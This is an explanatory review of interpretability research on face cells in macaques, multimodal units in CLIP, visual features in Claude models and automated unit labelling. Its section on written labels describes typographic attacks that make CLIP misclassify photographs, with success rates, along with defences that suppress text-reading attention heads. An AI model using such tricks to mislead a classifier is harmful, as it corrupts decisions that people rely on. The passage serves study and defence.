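A face cell's response can be modelled as **c** · **f** + *c*₀, where **f** describes the face, **c** is the cell's preferred axis and *c*₀ is a constant. A cell with **c** = (3, 4) and *c*₀ = 0 can't distinguish a face at (2, 1) from a very different face at (−2, 4), because it gives 6 + 4 = 10 for the first and −6 + 16 = 10 for the second. Chang and Tsao confirmed this prediction by designing faces that looked very different but produced identical responses in a cell. A second cell with **c** = (4, −3) and *c*₀ = 25 does distinguish the two faces, giving 30 for the first and 5 for the second. Enough cells with different axes can specify any face.

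In a commentary, Rossion and Taubert (2017) objected to the claim that Chang and Tsao's work had "cracked the code" for recognising individuals. Researchers had long known that face cells respond differently to different faces and had proposed that populations of cells identify them. Rossion and Taubert thought Chang and Tsao had argued against a straw man, the idea that a single cell identifies each face.

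### Whether face cells are specific to faces

If a face cell computes a weighted sum of features, those features needn't be specific to faces. In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) recorded from cells in and around the face patches of macaques while showing them hundreds of objects. Each cell's pattern of responses to the objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. Colour and simple measures of shape didn't explain this connection. On this view, a face cell responds to a direction in a general space of object features, and faces lie far along that direction.

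A follow-up, *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024), tested how face cells respond to objects that look like faces to people. The cells responded to individual parts, such as the dark holes in a leather belt, even when the parts weren't arranged like a face. A model of each cell's responses to ordinary objects also predicted its preference for the face-like ones. The model used features from a network trained on ImageNet, so those features may reflect some exposure to faces during training.

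Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, found a comparable result outside the face patches. They used the responses of single recording sites in macaques to guide two image generators, one that produces textures and one that produces whole objects. One site in the posterior inferotemporal cortex guided the texture generator towards a brown curved surface and the object generator towards a bird on grass. The site responded about equally to both images, and the curve also appeared in the bird's neck. A researcher using only the object generator might have called the site a bird detector.

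The main reply to Vinken came in March 2026, when Shi, Bi and colleagues published *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*. They showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 objects, and described each image with 60 numbers derived from a late layer of AlexNet. They then calculated each cell's preferred axis separately from its responses to objects and to faces. If a cell used one general code, the two axes should have matched.

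The axes based on objects didn't match those based on faces. The object-based axes consistently pointed towards the region of the space where faces lie, as Vinken's account predicts, but the face-based axes pointed in many directions. Neither kind could predict the responses that the other was based on.

A model fitted to objects might extrapolate badly to faces, and that alone would make the axes differ. To check, Shi's team ran the same analysis on AlexNet's own units, each of which has a single axis by construction. The two axes agreed for these units, so the mismatch in the monkeys was probably real.

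Timing explained much of the difference between the cells' axes for faces and objects. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the two axes were aligned. At around 100 milliseconds, the axis for faces changed, and in 62% of the cells it reversed along the two main dimensions. A cell that had responded most to the most typically face-like faces now responded least to them. The cells also became sensitive to finer differences between faces, and the researchers could reconstruct a particular face more accurately from the later activity. These changes did not occur when the monkeys saw objects. The main results come from 151 of 310 cells in one patch, because the researchers could compare axes only where the model predicted a cell's responses to both faces and objects. A second patch showed a similar change slightly later.

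These findings fit with Vinken's more easily than the titles suggest. A general code accounts well for how a cell detects a face, and a face-specific code takes over when the cell helps tell faces apart. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), the psychologist Shahab Bakhtiari, who wasn't involved in the work, says the two theories "were looking at the same thing" at different moments. Another outside researcher, Johannes Fahrenfort, is less sure that the switch marks a move from detection to discrimination, and suggests it could reflect a change in conscious experience instead.

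AlexNet has no equivalent of this switch, because it processes each image in a single pass and each unit produces one fixed response. Its face channel is therefore at most a reasonable model of a face cell's first response. Tsao, who led the monkey research, told The Transmitter that early results suggest that circuits within the face patches cause the change, but that her team doesn't yet have conclusive evidence.

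## Units that respond to a thing in photographs, drawings and words

AlexNet's channel 151 responds to many kinds of face, but all of them share a rough layout. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI reported a unit in CLIP, a network that learns to match images with text, that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". These images have no shape or texture in common, so CLIP probably learned to connect them from the captions.

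### What captions ask of a vision network

CLIP is a pair of networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the pair on 400 million captioned images from the internet. At each step the networks receive *N* = 32,768 images with their captions, so each image has one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. Training minimises

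$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\Big[\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\Big]$$

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between the lists for image *i* and caption *j*, and τ is a learned constant that sets how much small differences count. The first term rewards picking the right caption for each image, and the second rewards picking the right image for each caption.

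This task requires more than recognising objects. Suppose 100 captions in the batch each name a different man at a microphone. A network that recognises only a man and a microphone can give the right caption a probability of at most 1%, for a loss of −ln 0.01 = 4.6. A network that also recognises who the man is can bring the loss close to zero. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, similarly argue that captioning popular photographs requires cultural knowledge.

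They also point out that networks trained on text tend to learn features for topics. In CLIP, either the text network has to lose those features or the image network has to develop counterparts. They saw similar features in an earlier version that predicted captions word by word, so training on captions seems to matter more than the task of matching them to images.

In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) found that captions improved performance on new classification tasks when the dataset was large and the captions were descriptive and consistent, but could make it worse in other cases. They measured how well the features transferred, not how abstract single units were.

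### Units for people, emotions and places

Goh's team included several people who had worked on the InceptionV1 catalogue. They studied the last convolutional layer of the image network in four CLIP models, mainly one called RN50x4. They used feature visualisations and dataset examples, and also drew English words as images and recorded which words activated each unit most. The image network received these words as pixels, and the text network was not involved.

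In a sample of 50 units, the team judged 38 interpretable, 9 polysemantic with interpretable parts, and 3 uninterpretable. Because the sample is small, the true share of interpretable units could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

The team tested a unit for Donald Trump more closely by hand-labelling about 650 images from its whole range of activation. More than 90% of the images that activated the unit by over 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The unit responded to photographs, caricatures and "Make America Great Again" hats, and more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence. Photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags pushed its activation well below zero. As with the curve detectors, this kind of test measures how often a strongly activating image is related to Trump, but not how many pictures of Trump the unit misses.

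Dozens of units respond to emotions. The happiness unit responds to smiles and to words like "joy", and the surprise unit responds to "OMG!" and to shocked faces, even mostly hidden ones. CLIP recognises many more emotions than it has units for, apparently by combining units. "Bored" is roughly relaxed plus grumpy, and "jealous" is success plus grumpy. To test these combinations, the researchers raised the activation of the strongest unit in each while the network processed a blank image, and the score for the matching emotion word rose. They had also simplified the combinations by hand, so the combinations leave out some of what the network uses.

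By a conservative count, about 4% of units respond to regions of the world, including their place names, flags, buildings, clothing and faces. Many also respond to the right part of an unlabelled map. For one East African unit, researchers labelled more than 400 images. Flags and country names produced the strongest activations, but the far more common medium activations came mostly from people's ethnicity, which a label based only on the top images would have missed. Some associations are also prejudiced. For example, a unit for the Middle East responds to terrorism.

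These units are far from a complete list of what CLIP can recognise. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, CLIP often recognises photographs of San Francisco, but the team found no single unit or simple combination of units for the city.

### The comparison with human cells

In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported that electrodes implanted in epilepsy patients had recorded single cells that responded to particular people in several formats. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* compares the best-known of these cells with two artificial units.

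| Stimulus | Human "Halle Berry" cell | CLIP unit 244 | InceptionV1 unit 483 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Halle Berry, also in costume | Spider-Man in costume, and spiders | People's faces |
| Drawings | Sketches of her | Comics and spider icons | No significant response |
| Written words | Her name | "Spider" and others | No significant response |

The resemblance is real, but the table compares three chosen examples and gives little evidence of how common such responses are. The CLIP unit is also less specific than the human cell, since it responds to ordinary spiders as well as to one character. Goh and colleagues note that such units respond to associated things, unlike "grandmother neurons", hypothetical cells that each respond very specifically to one complex thing, such as a person's grandmother. They are also wary of the term "concept neuron", because it might encourage people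 to read too much into the artificial units. They prefer to think of the units as visual versions of topic features, which respond most to one subject and more weakly to related things.

Later recordings complicate the comparison with human neurons. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,581 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus of 19 patients, and found some that encode faces by visual features shared by several faces. A cell that responds to one person in a small set of photographs might therefore also respond to people who look similar. This does not explain the cells that respond to a written name, because a name has no facial features.

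### Written labels that change the answer

If a unit responds to both a thing and its name, writing the name on something else might make the network misclassify that object. Goh's team put wrong labels on household objects, and the labels often changed how CLIP classified them. They then automated the test by printing a word at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which changed 7 to 8% of the pixels.

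| Printed text | Intended wrong answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

Without the added text, CLIP classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly. The team found three of these attacks by looking for units that respond to particular text. One unit responds to piggy banks and to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs. The labels on these units therefore led to a correct prediction about the whole network, which is better evidence for the labels than a set of matching pictures. But the success rates come from hand-picked words, so a random word would probably do worse.

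Each attention step in a vision transformer has several parallel parts, called heads, which each gather their own information from the patches. *Dyslexify* (2025) reports that attention heads add the information about written words in transformer versions of CLIP, and describes a defence that switches some of these heads off.

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found these heads without labelled images. They trained a sparse dictionary on each head in the last fifth of the network, then measured how similar the images that activated each feature were to one another. Images that activate an object feature tend to look alike, while those that activate a text feature may share only some lettering. They then stopped the text heads from passing information from the patches to CLIP's output.

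Averaged over five models, accuracy on one set of mislabelled images rose from 45.6% to 82.4%. On three other sets it rose from 55–58% to 70–75%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 81.5% to 80.5%. So the network still held the information about the object, but the written word had mostly overridden it. Reading words and recognising objects are at least partly separate processes in these transformers, even if their results are combined later. Goh's RN50x4 is a convolutional network with a single attention step at the end, so it may combine words and objects differently.

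### What later studies of CLIP changed

Goh and colleagues had already noticed that some units combine several meanings, often with an apparent link between them, such as one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and Berend (2025) found hundreds of surprising components in transformer versions of CLIP, including ones linked to words with several meanings, compound nouns and visible lettering. This supports the idea that wording shapes what CLIP groups together.

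Single units correspond less neatly to single concepts in the transformer versions. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, traced how units influence the output through later attention heads. Each unit mattered for less than 2% of images, many units represented the same concept, and a typical unit represented several concepts, such as ships and cars. The team used these overlaps to generate misleading pictures without any writing in them. CLIP classified about 23 of 100 dog pictures as deer, but for four other pairs of categories only 5 to 8 of 100 pictures misled it.

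In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) studied the same kind of network as Goh's team and split each unit's effect by the attention head it passes through. Approximating each unit's effect by a single direction reduced ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, but using one direction for each pair of unit and head did not reduce accuracy. "Butterfly unit" is a fair summary of a unit with finer parts, such as a path that mainly carries butterflies on clothing. Even the pairs of unit and head remain somewhat polysemantic.

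Sparse autoencoders are another way to separate a unit's meanings. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that their features are closer to having a single meaning than CLIP's own units are. When a language model receives CLIP's image features, changing one autoencoder feature could also add a concept to the model's output or remove it.

It is less clear whether images and captions share these features. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all features respond only to images or only to captions. *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) classes most features as shared, but it counts a feature as shared if its balance between images and text is within one standard deviation of the average.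 If those balances followed a bell curve, about 68% of features would count as shared whatever the network had learned.

Part of the split probably comes from the autoencoder. In *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) added a penalty of √(*z*² + *w*²) for each feature, where *z* is its activation for an image and *w* its activation for the caption. The penalty is 2 if the image and caption activate two different features at strength 1, but about 1.41 if they activate the same one. Adding it produced more shared features. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a shared dictionary exists whenever a split one does, but the proof allows one new entry for every image and caption pair, so it can't show that CLIP itself uses shared features.

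### Eyes and mouths in text drawings

Anthropic's *Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, October 2025) reported features in Claude language models that respond to faces in text. The researchers used sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of models from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5. One feature responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the eyes of a face drawn with keyboard characters (ASCII art), and to the eyes in SVG code, which describes a picture as a list of shapes. An eye in SVG might be a black circle with a given centre and radius. The researchers removed any comments from the code that might identify the parts.

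The models received all of this input, both drawings and code, as text characters, not as the picture a person would see.

The eye feature activates on an @ sign only after earlier characters have begun a face. An underscore, some slashes for the forehead and two @ signs are enough to activate it. In SVG, the small circle for an eye has to come after a larger circle for the face. When the team moved the eyes above the rest of the face, the activation disappeared. This makes sense because a language model processes text in order, so its activations at one point can't depend on what comes later.

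A drawing of a dog gave similar results. When the team rearranged the four lines of code for its eyes, only the circle they moved to the very top lost much of its activation. The ears and nose also activated the eye feature somewhat. When the team moved the mouth away from the eyes in the code, the mouth feature responded most to the dog's red collar. These mistakes suggest that the features depend on a guess about what a shape probably is, based on the shapes before it.

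The team then tested whether features could change a drawing. They gave Sonnet 4.5's base model the code for a smiling face, asked for a similar one, and suppressed a feature that is normally active before the word "smile". The model drew a frown, and with about half as much suppression it drew a straight mouth. The original mouth is a curve from (30, 60) to (70, 60) with a control point at (50, 80). SVG's y-coordinates increase downwards, so the middle of the curve, at y = 70, is below the ends. Moving the control point to y = 60 would give a straight mouth, and moving it to y = 40 would give a frown. Suppressing the same feature also turned an ASCII smile into a frown.

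This is good evidence that a feature connected with a word can affect the geometry of a drawing. It is weaker evidence about the eye and mouth features, because steering worked better with features that promote a particular output than with features that respond to the input. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary. The researchers show selected examples without error rates, and they haven't traced how the features become active.

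### Whether these features are visual

CLIP's units are at the top of a visual hierarchy. Their input is pixels, and even the written word "spider" passes through layers of visual processing before it reaches them. But a network trained only on images would be unlikely to group spiders with Spider-Man in one unit, or Philadelphia with Philip. Those groups follow names and topics, so language probably determined much of what the units group together.

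The evidence that the Claude features are visual is weaker. In the code for one dog drawn by a person, the nose came before the eyes, and no nose feature responded until the team moved the nose after the eyes. A nose and eyes that don't overlap look the same in either order, so the change in activation came from the order of the code. The test that moved the eyes before the face in the code is less clear, because a filled face drawn later would cover them. The features seem to use some information about shape and position, but they are best described as language features that a drawing in text can activate.

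*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes units in a transformer trained only on text that respond to particular image content once researchers connect the transformer to a vision network. Changing those units can remove a concept from the captions the transformer generates. A direct test of whether such units in CLIP depend on captions would be to train the same network on the same images with and without captions, then check whether a unit still responds to both spiders and Spider-Man.

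## Labelling every unit automatically, and testing the labels

Olah's team sorted 1,056 units of InceptionV1 by hand, but doing that for every layer of every new network would take too long. Since 2017, researchers have written programs that give each unit a label and a score for how well the label fits. These programs let researchers compare whole networks, but many commonly used scores can't distinguish a correct label from one that is far too broad or too narrow.

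### Comparing a unit with labelled pixels

Most later work builds on the method in *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). The method treats each unit as if it marked out one kind of thing in an image, and measures how well the area where the unit responds strongly matches the area people labelled as that thing.

The method for labelling units starts with Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. A black pixel on a cat's leg, for example, is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

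The program runs every image through the network and finds the activation that a given unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It then enlarges the unit's coarse grid of activations to the size of the image and marks every pixel above that threshold. The marked pixels are the unit's mask, *M*. For each concept *c*, with labelled pixels *L*, the program computes the intersection over union (IoU):

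$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here *k* is the unit and *x* runs over the images. Suppose the unit's mask covers 500 pixels, the concept covers 800, and they share 200. Together they cover 500 + 800 − 200 = 1,100 pixels, so the IoU is 200/1,100, or about 0.18. The unit gets the label with the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 0.04.

A score of 0.18 is good compared with those of real units. The ResNet detectors that Bau and colleagues display on their project page score between about 0.09 and 0.29. The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If a mask and a concept cover 500 pixels each, 39 shared pixels are enough to pass, since the two cover 961 pixels in total and 39/961 is 0.041. Bau's team found that changing the cut-off affected the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

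The score also depends on how much space a concept takes up. If a unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and sky covers 20%, the IoU can't exceed 0.025, even if every marked pixel shows sky. A low score can therefore mean that the label is wrong or that the unit picks out a small part of something large.

### Colours, textures, parts and objects by layer

To check the labels, the team had raters look at the image patches that most activated each unit of an AlexNet trained on Places and write a short phrase for the unit. Other raters then decided whether the phrase was valid. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer version of the work, sorts the units with a valid phrase by type.

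| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with a valid phrase | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Raters accept the human phrase | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Raters accept the automatic label | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

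In AlexNet, colour units fall from 63% of the interpretable units in the first layer to 6% in the last, while object units rise from 4% to 59%. The remaining units respond to materials and scenes. This is good evidence that features become more complex in deeper layers, though the counts rely on phrases people wrote to describe a handful of the image patches that most activate each unit. The "object" label can't be right for the two first-layer units that received it, because the filters there are only 11 pixels wide. A second group of raters accepted the phrases for those two units only half the time.

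Automatic labels did worst in the first layer, where Broden's colours and textures matched a good interpretation for only a minority of units. In the last layer, the labels came closer to the phrases people gave.

### How a whisker detector becomes a cat detector

Matching against labelled images linked unit 372 of InceptionV1's mixed3b to cats, although the unit appears to detect left-pointing whiskers. The limited vocabulary of labels helps explain this mismatch.

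If a cat covers 2,000 pixels and its whiskers take up 100, a unit that marks exactly the whiskers has an IoU of 100/2,000 = 0.05 with "cat", which is enough to pass. If the vocabulary has no word for whiskers, "cat" may well be the best match. Broden could not have supplied "left-pointing" in any case, because Bau's team merged labels that differed only in position, such as "left" and "top".

There are other cases like unit 372. Several units in mixed3b look like ordinary detectors for curves, divots, boundaries or eyes, but the same kind of matching weakly linked them to objects that such an early layer could hardly detect. Network Dissection labelled one AlexNet unit "crosswalk" where people wrote "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where people wrote "windows".

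Covering the whiskers or mirroring the photograph could show which of the two labels fits unit 372. A cat detector should still respond after either change, but a detector for left-pointing whiskers should not. The IoU doesn't test this, because it only measures where the unit is active in unaltered images.

### Rotating the axes

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues argued that random mixtures of high-level units were as interpretable as the units themselves. If any direction in a layer's activation space were as meaningful as a single unit, there would be little reason to catalogue units. Bau and colleagues tested the claim by rotating the axes of a layer.

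Suppose a layer has two units, and a dog produces the activations (1, 0) while a car produces (0, 1). Rotating these activations by 45 degrees gives (0.71, −0.71) for the dog and (0.71, 0.71) for the car. The first unit now responds equally to both, so neither "dog" nor "car" fits it as a label. The two units together still distinguish dogs from cars perfectly, and changing the next layer's weights could undo the rotation.

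The team applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones with typical weights of about 1/16. The number of different concepts matched by at least one unit fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotation barely affected the network's accuracy. When Zhou's team froze the lower layers and retrained the top ones, the network reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

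Single units in AlexNet are easier to interpret than random directions, but the network doesn't need this property to classify well. The test doesn't show whether single units are the most interpretable directions. A sparse autoencoder is trained to find good directions, so it could find ones that are easier to interpret than either single units or random directions.

The rotated layers also show that looking at only a few top images can be misleading. For heads, the patches that most activated a random mixture of units looked about as consistent as those for a real unit. The difference appeared only in the IoU, which is measured over the whole dataset.

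### Switching units off

A unit can have an accurate label and still be of no use to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, argued that the units researchers find most interesting may be among the least important. They measured how strongly each unit preferred one category of image:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

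Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the category that activates it most, and μ_−max is its average activation across all the others. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5, and one that responds to only one category scores 1. The team then ablated the units one at a time and measured how much the network's performance dropped.

A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much it mattered to the network. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Selective units were no more important in a ResNet trained on ImageNet either. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units, or searching for the images that activate them most, might be misleading.

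The warning applies less directly to feature catalogues than it seems to, because Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for categories and said they hadn't measured it for features. An edge detector responds to photographs of almost everything, so its category selectivity is close to zero however accurate its label is, and removing it could reduce accuracy on every category. That fits the CIFAR-10 result, where the early layers produced most of the negative correlation.

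Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeating the ablations but looking at each category separately. In an AlexNet trained on Places, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. With 365 categories, a loss of 23 percentage points in one of them lowers the average by just 0.06 points, so overall accuracy barely reflects this kind of damage.

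For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10%. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall category by 50%. The largest drop among 365 categories will always look somewhat bad by chance, but chance doesn't explain why removing a bed detector lowers accuracy on bedrooms. Removing selective units did the most damage to individual categories but little damage to overall accuracy, so both teams' measurements can be right.

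In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) measured how independent each unit is of the others in its layer, without using labels. They again concluded that interpretable units aren't critical to how well a network generalises. That conclusion concerns general performance, where Zhou's team also found little effect.

The most detailed ablations come from the follow-up to Network Dissection, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020). The paper studied VGG-16, a deeper network than AlexNet, again trained on scenes. It replaced the human pixel labels with a program that recognises 1,825 concepts. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

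One of those units detects aeroplanes, although the training labels only named places such as "runway" and "hangar". A unit can detect an object well even when its activations only roughly match the area the object covers in the image. This unit's IoU was only 0.09, but a simple threshold on its activation separated aeroplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

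To find out what the network uses to recognise ski resorts, the researchers removed each unit in turn and ranked the units by how much each removal impaired recognition. The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Choosing among all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
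| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Guessing gives 50% in the middle column and 0.27% in the last. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene left accuracy at 53.0%, averaged over all 365 scenes. This is much stronger evidence than a matching label alone, because the researchers chose the units by their effect and then looked at the labels. They ranked units on the training images and tested them on others, so the ranking didn't simply fit noise.

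Units that mattered to many categories tended to have a higher IoU than units that mattered to one or none. This makes sense if a snow detector helps with ski resorts, glaciers and mountain cabins, while a unit that helps with only one scene can respond to any mixture of things that identifies that scene.

The same team also edited units in a network that generates pictures. Removing 20 tree units from a generator of outdoor church scenes erased more than half of the tree pixels, and the network filled in the buildings behind the trees. Switching on door units added a door where a window had been, but not in the sky. A unit's effect depends on the surrounding parts of the picture, which a one-word label doesn't describe.

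### Labels in free text

Network Dissection can only choose from the concepts in its dataset. Later methods write a description or choose from a much larger vocabulary. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes descriptions of units. For each of about 20,000 units in seven networks, the researchers showed three people the 15 images that activated the unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and asked what the regions had in common. They trained a captioning model on the answers.

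An ordinary captioning model prefers safe, vague descriptions. To counter this, MILAN scores a description *d* of the highlighted regions *E* by

$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d)$$

The first term measures how likely a person would be to describe these regions as *d*, and the second lowers the score of phrases that people use for all kinds of units. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.30 for these regions and 0.05 in general, while "grass near animals" has 0.10 and 0.0001. With λ = 0.2, the value MILAN uses, the scores are −0.60 and −0.46. The more specific phrase scores higher, although people would use it for these regions only a third as often. One real unit in a scene classifier responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone.

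The team judged MILAN with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. On an ImageNet AlexNet that MILAN hadn't seen in training, its descriptions scored 0.38 against the human ones, and Network Dissection's scored 0.24. In its own comparison, a successor, *DeViL* (2023), averaged 0.382 and MILAN 0.362. These scores measure agreement with what people wrote about 15 top images, so a method could score perfectly and still repeat every mistake people make from those images. MILAN also made its own mistakes, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes and missing the cupcakes in a unit for dog faces and cupcakes.

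*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to label units without collecting human descriptions. It computes how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image in a large collection, then records the unit's average activation on the same images. It chooses the word that best fits the images that strongly activate the unit, correcting for words that fit many units in the layer. The formula has the same form as MILAN's, but the probabilities come from CLIP. Labelling five layers of a ResNet took under four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and over four hours for Network Dissection.

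Researchers can test automatic labels on the units in a network's final layer, because training assigns each of these units to a known category. With the 1,000 ImageNet category names as possible labels, CLIP-Dissect labelled 95% of the final units correctly. Its accuracy depends heavily on how it compares words with activations. Plain cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point the same way, got only 15.9% right.

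Hidden units are harder to label. In a check of 500 random units, the descriptions were a good match for 65.5% on average. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues applied the method to vision transformers in *From Colors to Classes* (2025). They cite the original user study as finding that 20 to 30% of units have no simple label, and they kept only labels with above-average scores. The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the labels are for units in the middle of a network, which were not trained to match words.

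CLIP-Dissect can label a unit correctly without any picture of what the unit detects. It named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units using images with no dogs in them, and it identified heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. So a label such as "heron" can rest on CLIP's associations instead of on evidence that the unit responds to herons. A hidden unit that responds to dolphins might get the same label.

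Newer methods use large language models to label units. Describe-and-Dissect writes a detailed description from the images that activate a unit most strongly. MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent) can also run experiments, using tools that generate and edit images. An agent like this could cover a cat's whiskers in an image and test whether unit 372 still responds.

Other pipelines use a model to predict activations from the label. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses GPT-4o to explain units and a simulator to check the explanations. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a language model reads captions of image patches and a feature's activation on each, from 0 to 10. It proposes an explanation, then predicts activations from it. In one published example, the feature scored 5 on a patch of grass and 6 on a patch of cloudy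 sky. Because the model never sees the patches, its label will leave out any texture or angle they share that the captions don't mention.

### Which scores can tell a good label from a bad one

With so many methods, we need a way to compare their labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example. A unit responds to pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the dogs and the cat.

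| Label | Active images that fit the label | Fitting images that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

In the most common human test, people look at the images that activate a unit most strongly and judge whether its label fits. If those images show pets, "animal" fits as well as "pet". The original human checks of Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect both worked this way, so their acceptance rates can't rule out labels that are much too broad.

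Two tests apply this idea to any score. One randomly removes a correct label from half of the images it applies to, and the other adds the label to extra images. The score should fall in both cases. Of 18 scores, only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

One measure that fails is the difference between a unit's average activation on images that fit the label and on those that don't. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show pets, and the unit gives 1 for each of them and 0 for the rest, so the difference is 1. If the label covers only half of the pet images, the average over fitting images is still 1, and the average over the others rises only to 50/9,950, or about 0.005. The difference falls only to 0.995 even though the label misses half of what the unit detects, while the IoU drops from 1 to 0.5.

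The result also depends on which test images researchers choose. Correlation normally passes, but it fails when they calculate it on a mixture of top images and random ones. A pipeline in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) computes F1 from held-out images that activate the feature, with random images as negatives. Adding heatmaps of where the model attends typically raised F1 by 0.2. That comparison is useful, but random negatives would rarely include a bear or a flamingo, so the label "animal" could score well for a "pet" feature here too.

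Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that properly testing one label on one unit costs about $600, because three people have to check every image in the dataset. Their raters were also wrong about 13% of the time, so for a rare concept false positives would far outnumber true ones. Cammarata's team had the same problem with rare curves.

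The researchers cut the cost of their full comparison from $108,000 to $720 in two ways. They showed raters mostly the images that affect the correlation most, then corrected for the uneven sampling. They also accounted for the chance that each rater's answer was wrong.

Linear Explanations, which describes a unit as a weighted sum such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, performed best, beating the methods based on language models on two vision networks. Oikarinen and Weng developed that method themselves, and a weighted sum is well suited to a test based on correlation. Still, the result makes sense for polysemantic units, because a sentence about a unit's top images usually covers only its strongest meaning, while the sum can include the weaker ones.

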